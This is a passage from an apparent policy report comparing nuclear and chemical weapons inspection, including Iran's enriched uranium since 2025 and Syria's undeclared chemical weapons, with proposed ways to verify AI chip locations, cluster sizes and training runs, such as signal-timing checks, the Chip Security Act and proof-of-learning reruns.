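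The agency's annual conclusion about a state depends on which rules the state has accepted. For a state with only the basic agreement, the agency concludes that declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. For a state that also has a protocol, it can conclude, after a long evaluation, that all nuclear material did. About 70 states receive this broader conclusion each year, although more than 130 have a protocol in force. Argentina, Brazil and Egypt, among others, have long declined to sign a protocol.

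### Iran since the strikes of June 2025

Outsiders exposed Iran's two best-known enrichment plants. An exile group revealed the plant at Natanz in 2002, and the United States, Britain and France revealed the one at Fordow in 2009, days after Iran had reported it to the agency. Iran signed an Additional Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, and applied it voluntarily for two periods.

During the second of these, inspectors went to places that Iran had never declared as nuclear sites. Israeli agents had stolen part of Iran's nuclear archive in 2018, and the records helped direct the search. Crisis Group reports that after an agreement on 26 August 2020 about two such places, inspectors visited one, took environmental samples, and were due to visit the other within weeks. Samples from several places contained uranium particles that Iran could not explain to the agency's satisfaction. On 12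 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities.

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and had withdrawn its staff by the end of the month.

Until then, the agency had known a good deal about Iran's declared uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), a report to the board dated 4 June, puts the enriched stock on the day of the first strikes at 9,874.9 kg, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60% material and estimated the other 8 kg partly from the plants' operating records. No other state without nuclear weapons has produced uranium enriched to this level under the NPT.

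The 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities of 25 kg each. The 440.9 kg made up less than a twentieth of Iran's enriched uranium by weight.

The agency can no longer say how much of the stock exists or where it is. It has lost "continuity of knowledge", its term for the unbroken chain of measurements, seals and camera footage that lets inspectors trust an old figure. Its latest report, sent to member governments on 13 November 2026, again records that the agency has been unable to verify the near-weapons-grade stock since the bombing, according to the Associated Press (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*). The agency's guidelines call for a check on such material every month, and by the time of the report it had missed 17 checks.

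Inspectors have resorted to satellite images, which can show lorries but not the contents of a container. Early in 2026 the IAEA saw in commercial satellite images that there was regular traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. It asked to visit and Iran declined. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in March that he believed a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was in those tunnels, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

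Reuters also reports that Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing started, and still have not seen it. The agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. The agency wants Iran to follow a rule that requires governments to supply design information as soon as they decide to build a plant. Iran stopped applying that rule in February 2021, when it also stopped applying its Additional Protocol.

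Iran gives several reasons for keeping inspectors out. It told the agency in November that talks on inspections could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear sites, and it complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme. Its ambassador has called safe access to the bombed plants materially impossible. The first reason has some merit. A declaration gives other governments a plant's location and a description of it, and any state that watched the strikes might now wonder whether declaring a plant makes it a target.

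But the argument does not explain everything Iran has done. The IAEA counts 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 attacks did not hit. In November 2025, Grossi told the board (2025) that inspectors had returned to many of them. Inspections stopped after Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026, and have resumed only at the Bushehr power station, where inspectors last went in September. Iran has also not supplied the written report on the affected plants and their material that its agreement requires, although it could send one without admitting inspectors.

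If inspectors return to the bombed sites, they will find it very hard to account for all the uranium, because some may be under rubble and some may have leaked from broken containers. A shortfall of 30 kg, more than half of a significant quantity, could then be the result of theft, diversion or bomb damage. The longer the gap in monitoring lasts, the less the pre-war figures will help inspectors tell these apart.

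On 9 September 2026 the board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The Council imposed sanctions after the last such referral, in 2006, but the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judges that it is unlikely to act this time, because Russia and China voted against the referral and both have a veto. In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany again pressed Iran to readmit inspectors (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

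### How the OPCW chooses whom to visit

Chemical inspectors have many more places to look and far less reason to suspect any of them. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets different rules for each kind of site:

- Schedule 1 sites are few, and inspectors return to them regularly.
- Every Schedule 2 site above the inspection threshold gets a first visit, and later ones depend on the risk that inspectors think its chemicals and activities pose. The government has at least 48 hours' notice, and a visit can last up to four days.
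- Inspectors choose Schedule 3 sites and plants that make only unscheduled chemicals by a weighted lottery. The weights take account of geography and of what the OPCW knows about each plant. The government has five days' notice, and a visit normally lasts no more than a day.

At the plant, managers brief the inspectors and show them round. The inspectors compare the records with the declaration and check that the equipment suits the declared work. They may also take samples and test them on site. To protect trade secrets, they can set their instruments to recognise only chemicals relevant to the Convention.

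In 2019, the last year before the pandemic disrupted travel, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections: 11 at Schedule 1 sites, 42 at Schedule 2 sites, 19 at Schedule 3 sites and 169 at plants making unscheduled organic chemicals. At that rate, the 4,617 declared plants in this last group would each be inspected about once every 27 years on average. If a government were misusing one of them, there would be roughly a 17% chance that random selection would send inspectors there within five years.

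A site is less likely to be inspected in a country with a large chemical industry, because the Chemical Weapons Convention limits how many random inspections each country must accept. The annual limit is three plus 5% of the country's sites, or 20, whichever is lower, so a country with 1,000 sites receives at most 20.

No routine industry inspection is publicly known to have uncovered a weapons programme. This is weak evidence that none exists, since the inspections cover only declared plants. They mainly check whether declarations are correct. They probably also deter governments from using declared plants for weapons work, and they have taught officials and companies what the rules require. The Convention relies on a different procedure to look for undeclared plants.

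### The inspection that nobody has requested

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can ask for a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused government has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours of receiving the request. On paper this is a stronger power than the IAEA has anywhere, but no government has used it since the Convention took effect in 1997.

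The United States has for years published reports accusing other members, including Russia and Iran, of breaching the Convention, yet it hasn't asked for an inspection. Governments rarely explain why they don't ask, but the procedure suggests some reasons.

A state that requests an inspection risks the inspectors finding nothing. The inspected state may wait up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country before letting it inside the perimeter, and may cover sensitive equipment. A small chemical operation is easier to remove in that time than an enrichment plant. If the inspectors left empty-handed, the accused government could claim that they had cleared it. The accuser would also have to say where to look, which might expose an intelligence source, and it might expect a request in return to inspect one of its own military laboratories.

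Governments can also raise a suspicion more quietly, by asking for clarification privately or through the Executive Council. When a former Russian spy was poisoned with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, Britain invited OPCW experts to confirm what the poison was, but did not ask to inspect Russia. After almost thirty years without a request for a challenge inspection, a government planning to cheat probably gives the threat of one little weight. Some diplomats would argue that the threat deters cheating even if nobody carries one out, which was plausible in 1997. The first state to request one would now be making a much graver accusation than the drafters intended.

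### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb Syrian forces. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships carried them out in 2014, during a civil war, and other member states destroyed them. The OPCW has also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared.

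The declared part of the programme was gone within a few years. From 2014 the OPCW doubted that Syria had declared everything, and it set up a team to review the declaration with Syrian officials. The team found traces of nerve agents in samples from places where Syria had declared none. Syria changed its account more than a dozen times, often after such a finding. The inspectors could point out contradictions, but they depended on Syrian officials for documents, interviews and permission to visit sites. From 2021 Syria refused a visa to one of the team's experts, which held up the talks for more than two years.

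Meanwhile, people kept dying in chemical attacks. OPCW investigators concluded in 2020 that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks in March 2017, more than two years after the last of the declared chemicals had left Syria. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare what it still had. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the members suspended its right to vote, but no member asked for a challenge inspection.

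Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. The first two visits, in March and April 2025, covered a dozen sites in and around Damascus, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). The sites included the research centre long thought to have run the weapons programme.

The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), dated 24 May, shows that Syria's old declaration was far from complete. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW had information that more than 100 others might have been involved in the programme. Of 26 questions that OPCW staff had raised since 2014, 19 were still unresolved, and some concerned large quantities of agent. Laboratories had found chemical warfare agents in samples that inspectors took from decaying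 buried barrels. In early May a team found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, at several sites in the north and centre of the country.

Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria, including type used in notorious Ghouta massacre* (2026). By then the new government had arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. Britain called the discovery further proof that Assad had tried to deceive other countries. Russia, Assad's former ally, questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame. The new government has reasons to blame the old one, but the inspectors' samples and the munitions they saw are stronger evidence than either side's statements.

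By September, Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work there since 2014, and the OPCW confirmed the result (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). The Syrian state news agency reported in October that Syria had submitted about 100,000 documents (Jeles, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program*, 2026).

Inspection has been slow even with Syria's consent. By May 2026, after more than a year's work, inspectors had visited just over 20 of the suspected sites, and at that pace the rest would take four or five more years. Fighting in the region forced them to leave for some weeks in the spring. After they visited the Aleppo area in January, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site that Syria had reported to the OPCW, and the army opened an investigation. Once inspectors find a site, they also have to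 establish what happened there before they can say whether Syria should have declared it. They thought Syria probably should have declared at least four of the places they had visited.

### Intelligence and consent

Libya had a similar experience on a smaller scale. Muammar Gaddafi's government joined the Convention in 2004 and declared a stock of mustard gas. After rebels overthrew him in 2011, the new authorities reported several hundred filled munitions that he had not declared, and inspectors confirmed that they were chemical weapons. In both Libya and Syria, the hidden stocks came to light because a new government gave inspectors access, not through routine inspection.

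South Africa shows how much inspectors can establish when the government that built the weapons cooperates. It had secretly built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the NPT in 1991. The agency's inspectors went through years of operating records from the enrichment plant, compared the uranium it should have produced with the uranium they could measure, and visited any site they asked to see. In 1993 President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the bombs. The agency found no evidence that the declared stock was incomplete, though small uncertainties remained, as they would for any plant that had handled loose material for years.

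Inspectors usually needed outside help to know where to look when the government was hostile. American satellite images and a defector helped in Iraq, as did exiles and stolen archives in Iran. North Korea is partly an exception, since inspectors discovered the false declaration through their own samples, but they used satellite photographs to identify the waste sites they then asked to see. Most such intelligence comes from a few governments with interests of their own, so a state under inspection can say, sometimes fairly, that its enemies are directing the search.

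The intelligence can also be wrong. In 2002 the United States and Britain accused Iraq of reviving its nuclear programme, and inspectors returned that November. They visited the suspected sites, took samples and found that documents about an alleged purchase of uranium from Niger were forged. On 7 March 2003 the agency told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived programme. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq 13 days later, searched the country for more than a year and also found no evidence of one.

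## Checking chips and what they compute

When inspectors measure a drum of enriched uranium, they learn where it is, how much uranium it holds and roughly what that uranium could be used for. With AI chips, they have to find out separately where the chips are, how many of them work together as one machine, and what they are computing.

Engineers have made the most progress on checking where chips are, mostly because the American government wants to know whether chips it bars from China have ended up there.

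### Five ways to find a chip

In *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five types of methods for checking where an exported chip is. Inspectors can visit the site, the owner can post the chip in for inspection, or the owner can show it on video. Companies can also track chips with inventory software. The fifth type, geolocation, estimates a chip's position from satellite signals, the networks the chip connects to, or the time a message takes to reach the chip and come back.

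The researchers asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only site visits and signal timing met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some on accuracy or verifiability too. Satellite positioning is also a poor choice because its signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

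To choose between the two remaining methods, site visits and signal timing, the team simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Feldgoise told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (October 2026), that site visits did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing in any of the scenarios. The advantage of timing grows with the number of chips, because checking another thousand chips from a server costs far less than sending an inspector to visit them. CSET would still send inspectors to follow up suspicious results.

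The simulations are good evidence about which method is cheaper, but they can't show how much smuggling either would stop. Nobody knows how many chips smugglers move, and Feldgoise said the deterrent effect of making smuggling more expensive is unknowable. He expects location checks to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs. CSET judges the cost feasible but "non-trivial", and warns that the shortcomings of these methods have received too little attention.

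### How timing limits the distance

Signal timing works because nothing travels faster than light. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), an early paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described delay-based checks as the most promising approach.

Suppose that a chip should be in a data centre near Kuala Lumpur, and that officials trust a server in the city. The server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, which shows that this particular chip answered and that nobody prepared the reply in advance. The server measures how long the exchange took:

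greatest possible distance = speed of light × time for the round trip ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If a server receives a chip's reply two milliseconds after contacting it, the signal has travelled at most 600 km there and back, so the chip is within 300 km of the server. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip in Shenzhen would take at least 17 milliseconds to reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur.

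Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and rarely take the straightest route, so the measurement can make a chip look farther away than it is but never nearer. A quick reply is strong evidence that the chip is close. A slow reply may mean that the chip has moved or only that the network was busy, so CSET treats a failed check as a lead rather than as proof.

CSET estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell the data centres of Johor, in southern Malaysia, from those of Singapore across the strait, or to show whether two chips are in the same building. Timing also can't reveal who is using a chip, so it would not detect a customer in China renting a chip in Malaysia over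 the internet. A chip that does not respond may have been stolen, broken down, or gone into a data centre that its owner keeps offline for security.

The check also depends on the key staying secret, because anyone who obtained it could have another device answer for the chip. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by its hardware characteristics instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognised chips it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small tests.

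The closest nuclear equivalent is a seal on a drum of plutonium. The IAEA fits its seals under an agreement with the government concerned, whereas in the American plan one country would check on goods it has sold to others. CSET recommends that a third party, certified by the US Commerce Department's export control bureau, run the servers. China would be unlikely to accept that arrangement in a treaty, and chips made in China would lack keys that American servers recognise. An international version would need a neutral operator and the cooperation of Chinese manufacturers.

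### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Under the original bill, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from a Washington think tank, advanced chips would need "chip security mechanisms" before export, and exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its main provisions:

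- Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department must require a security mechanism for every covered chip that anyone exports or moves within a foreign country. The mechanism has to allow reliable checks on whether the chip has gone to a forbidden destination, as far as practicable.
- The mechanism can be software, hardware or a physical measure, such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. The department decides which will do.
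- Within the same year, the department must make companies report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, including when there are signs of tampering.
- The department studies stronger mechanisms for up to two years, and may then take up to two more to require them.
- It may keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip, but does not have to.

Nvidia objected that its chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A kill switch would let someone turn off a chip remotely. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that the bill's text cannot be read as requiring any mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, including kill switches and geofencing. Geofencing stops a chip from working outside a set area. The reply is convincing on kill switches because a chip can answer a signed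 question without giving anyone power over it. However, the extra software could still contain flaws for attackers to exploit.

Other critics doubt that the plan is practical. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that the bill does not fit the way companies build, deploy and move chips. The committee's version partly addresses this by allowing offline data centres to use on-site audits instead of signal timing. According to a summary by Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster, a backer of the bill, that the tracking was technically doable.

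On 30 November, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips to American auditors. Nvidia gave no starting date. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. Bloomberg, cited by Stanciuc, described the new measures as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. The tool relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's two newest chip families, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so they would not cover the H100s that many data centres bought earlier.

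Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, thinks the bill is too weak. The original version gave the department 180 days to require security mechanisms and reporting, half the time allowed by the March 2026 version. In the worst case, stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until four years after enactment. Rehman also points out that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them. Chemical inspectors give some plants five days' notice, but a rack of chips is much easier to move than a chemical plant. CSET recommends letting companies test several methods before regulators settle on one, which gives some support for leaving the department a choice.

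The bill has a larger gap as the basis for a treaty, because it covers only chips outside the United States. It would provide no information about American data centres, which hold more AI computing power than those of any other country, so China could not rely on it to check American compliance with a limit on training.

In July 2026 members of Congress moved to put the Act and two other export measures into the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on 3 December (Political Wire 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). The same day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Scott's committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips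 into China (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last the measures needed to go into the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Negotiators had not released the final text by 4 December. Faisal describes the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring. If the text keeps both options, an exporter could comply with inventory software, which CSET rated as insufficiently secure.

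### How many chips work together

Chips training a large model constantly exchange results, so 10,000 chips joined by fast cables in one building can do work that would be difficult for the same chips scattered across a thousand offices. An inspector therefore needs to know how the chips are connected as well as how many there are. President Biden's revoked order took this into account by applying its threshold of 10^20 operations a second only to clusters with network links faster than 100 gigabits a second, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. At the chip speed assumed earlier, that threshold is about 100,000 chips, so an owner of 50,000 would not have had to report them.

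The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues does not depend on outsiders finding such clusters, because governments would bring nearly all AI chips into declared sites, where international inspectors could count them and watch how owners used them. Owners could keep up to 16 H100s, or two standard servers, outside these sites. A university department with five such servers would have to move most of them to a declared site and use them over the internet. Its researchers could probably work much as before, since many already rent chips remotely, but they would lose some privacy.

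At a declared site, inspectors could check serial numbers against a registry, trace the cables and install cameras. Nuclear inspectors make similar checks at enrichment plants, where the piping between centrifuges partly determines how far a plant can enrich uranium. In January 2023, on an unannounced visit to Iran's Fordow plant, IAEA inspectors found that operators had connected two groups of centrifuges differently from what they had declared, a change that counting the centrifuges would not have revealed. Samples from the plant contained particles enriched to 83.7%, well above the declared 60%. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations, and the agency later accepted that this was possible.

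Outside declared sites, inspectors would have to rely on evidence such as satellite images and electricity use. The Amazon cluster of 20,000 chips mentioned earlier would draw at least 25 megawatts, or about 1.25 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. The table applies that figure to smaller and larger clusters.

| Chips in one place | Approximate power | What outsiders could notice |
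|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20 kilowatts | Almost nothing, since a small office building may use more |
| 1,000 | 1.25 megawatts | An unusually heavy user, but many factories use as much |
| 10,000 | 12.5 megawatts | Large cooling equipment and a substantial grid connection |
| 100,000 | 125 megawatts | A very large building, probably with its own substation |

Large sites are therefore hard to hide. Infrared images can show the heat from an undeclared data centre, as Ansari notes, and photographs can show its cooling equipment. A plant with a few thousand centrifuges probably needs less than a megawatt, so a cluster of 10,000 chips would be easier to spot than a hidden enrichment plant like Fordow. But climate models and molecular simulations also use a lot of electricity, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake such work for AI training.

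Electricity use is more helpful as an upper limit on a site's computing. A site that draws 25 megawatts cannot run much more than 20,000 chips of that kind. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so the limit has to assume the most efficient chips the owner could have. If those are twice as efficient, the same meter reading allows for twice as much computing. This method misses small clusters. Training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts, no more than a supermarket might use.

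### Six layers of verification

Finding out what the chips compute is the hardest of the three tasks. The fullest outline of how to do it is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a working paper led by researchers at RAND, an American research organisation. It draws on a review of earlier proposals and interviews with 18 experts, and covers only rules on the use of thousands of chips for several months.

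AI inspectors would divide the work as nuclear inspectors do, checking that a declaration is correct and that it is complete. To check correctness, they would confirm that a developer produced a model in the way it claimed and that the model has the required properties, such as passing a safety test. To check completeness, they would confirm that owners had accounted for all the computing at known data centres and that nobody had a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

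Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence, three that use technology and three that rely on people. The nuclear and chemical counterparts in the table are approximate.

| Layer | How it would work | State in 2025 | Nearest counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips log what they do, for confidential analysis | Some features are common, but their use for inspection poses unsolved problems | Tamper-proof instruments inside a nuclear plant |
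| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the traffic between chips and compare it with declared work | Researchers still have to design suitable taps or find them among existing products | Meters on the pipes of a nuclear plant |
| Sensors outside chips | Power meters estimate total computing, and trusted chips rerun parts of the declared work | Sensors, software tests and tamper-proof enclosures all need development | The plutonium material balance |
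| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Ready to set up | The defector who helped inspectors in Iraq |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Ready to use | Interviews with weapons scientists in Iraq and Syria |
| National intelligence | Governments share what their agencies find | In use for other purposes | The satellite photographs of North Korea's waste sites |

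Each layer is meant to reveal a violation without the others. If each had an independent 50% chance of catching a violation, a cheat would escape all six about once in 64 attempts. In practice the chances would not be fully independent. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence all depend on somebody knowing about the violation, so a government that confined the secret to a small, loyal team would weaken all three. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent" and say the effectiveness of the last three is unclear.

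If a party refuses to cooperate, Baker and colleagues suggest treating the refusal as evidence of a violation, or as a violation in itself, as nuclear inspectors can. Governments have done this with mixed results. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach for failing to cooperate, but the finding did not reveal where the uranium was.

### Testing a claim without seeing the secrets

A developer's code, training data and weights are worth a lot of money, and a rival government might learn from them how to build a similar model. Inspectors therefore need a way to test the developer's claims without seeing the code, data or weights. One approach, known as proof-of-learning, is to rerun a small part of the training on computers that both sides trust.

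During the training run, the developer saves regular checkpoints. It computes a short fingerprint of each one, and of the code and data, and gives the inspectors only the fingerprints. Nobody can reconstruct a file from its fingerprint, but any change to the file changes the fingerprint, so the developer can't secretly swap files later. The inspectors then choose random stretches of the run, and the developer loads the files for those stretches into a small cluster in a locked room. Both sides have examined the cluster, and it has no connection to the outside. It starts from one checkpoint, repeats the calculations and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The inspectors learn only whether the two match.

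Inspectors who choose stretches at random need to repeat only a small part of the run. Suppose a run has 100,000 stretches and the developer has falsified 1% of them. If inspectors test 300, the chance that they miss every false one is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. They therefore have about a 95% chance of catching the developer after repeating 0.3% of the work. For a run on 10,000 chips, about 30 trusted chips could keep up, although a very large model might need more to fit in their memory. Nuclear inspectors sample in the same way when they measure only some of the drums in a storeroom.

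The comparison is inexact because computers round off their results and AI chips may add the same numbers in a different order each time, so even an honest rerun can give slightly different weights. Inspectors would have to allow a margin wide enough for honest differences but too narrow for a cheat to use, much as plutonium accountants set an alarm level. The developer might also prepare code or data to mislead the test. Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks among the problems that still need research.

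Rerunning a declared job can't reveal an undeclared one. To find undeclared jobs, inspectors would compare the declared work with the site's total computing, which they might estimate from its power use. That estimate could be wrong, because efficient software does more arithmetic with the same electricity. At a site with 10,000 chips, an error of 10%, ten times the gap in the earlier chip-hour example, could hide a run above the European threshold. Baker and colleagues therefore ask for better ways to work out the most computing a cluster could have done.

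The host and the inspectors would also both have to trust the equipment in the locked room. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began developing a way to confirm that sealed containers held plutonium from dismantled warheads without revealing anything about the warheads' design. Engineers built prototype instruments that measured the contents but showed only a red or a green light. The host had to be sure that the instrument leaked nothing, and the inspectors had to be sure that the host had not rigged it to show green. The three parties ended the project in 2002 and never put the instruments into routine use. A trusted cluster for AI would need both assurances, and its software would be much more complicated.

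### What exists and what would have to be built

Ansari graded 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use, taking the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. The mechanisms a treaty would need most were the least developed.

Cloud companies' billing records are the most readily available evidence of how chips are used. Companies already collect them to run their business, and they show how many chips a customer used, for how long and with what network. The records don't cover computers that an organisation runs for itself, and one cloud company can't see what its customers rent from another. A treaty inspector would also have to trust the company that kept them.

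Software can also guess from power use, network traffic and chip activity whether a job is AI training. In the tests that Ansari cites, such programs were right 95% of the time across ten types of model, but nobody had tested them systematically against users who tried to disguise their work. False alarms would be a problem even without disguise. If 100 of 10,000 large jobs were undeclared training and the program misclassified 5% of each kind of job, it would flag 95 of the 100, along with 495 innocent jobs. Inspectors would have to investigate about six jobs for each real case they found.

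A meter inside the chip that counts its operations would be much more precise. One design would spread small security blocks across the chip, each holding an allowance that falls as the chip works. When the allowance ran out, the chip would need a new licence. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Another design would put a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor everything that goes into and out of the chip, but nobody has published how much this would slow the chip down. H100s already have counters for debugging, which engineers could adapt at low cost, but Ansari thinks a determined cheat could defeat these more easily than the other two designs.

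No working prototype of a tamper-resistant meter existed when Ansari wrote in April 2026. He cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that the meters would take another four years to spread widely enough through the world's data centres. If work began at once, inspectors would wait five and a half to eight years. Ansari worries that chip manufacturing may be less concentrated by then, which would make it harder to get a meter into every chip.

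A chip that stops working when its licence expires would also conflict with the political promise behind the Chip Security Act. Supporters won over some critics by pointing out that the bill does not require a kill switch, and an expiring licence works much like one. Baker and colleagues also see a danger in such tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of them to enforce a rule.

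Devices outside the chip might be ready sooner because technicians could attach some of them to chips already in use, whereas the on-chip approach might mean replacing insecure chips. These devices would still need trusted clusters, new sensors and tamper-proof enclosures around the servers. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could probably get round both approaches until researchers make substantial progress on them.

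Ansari suggests that a chip or an enclosure need only record tampering reliably, as an IAEA seal does, rather than prevent it. Inspectors could then treat the computing at an affected site as unaccounted for.

The verification layers that rely on people could begin almost at once. Their record in nuclear inspection is discouraging. Iraq's weapons programme employed thousands of people during the 1980s, and the IAEA still missed it. Inspectors may find it easier to get information from people at an AI company, because engineers there change jobs often and many could speak to a foreign inspector at less risk than an Iraqi scientist under Saddam Hussein, at least in a country whose law protects them.

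## Controlling trade in the input

Trade controls limit who can buy an input, while inspections check it once somebody holds it. Governments can control trade through a treaty or a suppliers' club. Under a treaty, buyers and sellers accept the same rules, and a buyer that submits to inspection can expect to keep buying. In a suppliers' club, the governments whose companies make the goods agree on whom to refuse, and the buyers have no say. Governments have tried both for chemicals and nuclear goods. There is no treaty for AI chips and little coordination among supplier governments, so the controls are a series of American rules that also apply to foreign companies that use American technology.

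### Iraq's suppliers and the Australia Group

Between 1983 and 1988, during its war with Iran, Iraq used 1,800 tons of mustard gas and two nerve agents, 600 tons of sarin and 140 tons of tabun, according to Iraqi figures given in the Wilson Center's *We attacked them with chemical weapons and they attacked us*. Iraq's chemical weapons programme relied on foreign chemicals. States that want chemical weapons typically import the precursors, as Tucker (2008) explains in *Trafficking Networks for Chemical Weapons Precursors*, and many ordinary companies sell them. Export rules were generally permissive at the time, according to the Wilson Center, so much of what Iraq bought was legal to sell.

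The Week's *How Western companies sneakily sold chemical weapons components to Syria and Iraq* lists 19 countries whose firms made dual-use sales to Iraq, Libya or Syria. UN inspectors saw Iraq's purchasing records after the 1991 war, but the UN did not publish the sellers' names, to avoid embarrassing leading governments. Few sellers went to trial. In 2005, a Dutch court convicted the Dutch trader Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes. He had supplied Iraq with more than 1,000 tonnes of thiodiglycol, a mustard gas precursor.

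In March 1984 UN experts confirmed that Iraq was using chemical weapons. Several governments then began to require export licences for some precursors, but their lists differed, so a buyer refused in one country could try another. Australia proposed that the governments align their rules. Fifteen governments and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985. The group became known as the Australia Group and has grown to 42 governments and the European Union.

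The group has no treaty and cannot compel anyone. Its members keep common lists of precursors, manufacturing equipment and dangerous germs, and each government decides for itself whether to license a sale. When one refuses, it tells the others, and they are expected to consult it before approving essentially the same sale. This practice deals with the problem of 1984, since one member's refusal now has some influence on the others' decisions.

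It still relies on each member's judgement. In January 2012, months into the Syrian government's violent suppression of an uprising, Britain approved licences to export two listed precursors to Syria. In July, after the European Union tightened its sanctions, Britain revoked the licences before anything had been shipped.

Iraq responded to the new controls by building plants near Fallujah in the second half of the 1980s to make its own precursors. By the 1991 war it could make some of them but still imported the rest. The controls made Iraq spend money and effort, but they came too late to protect its victims. Iraqi forces gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja in March 1988, nearly three years after the Australia Group first met in Brussels. Iraq's case is a poor test of what a mature group can do, because in its early years the Australia Group had only a short list of chemicals that all members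 controlled, and Iraq had already bought a great deal.

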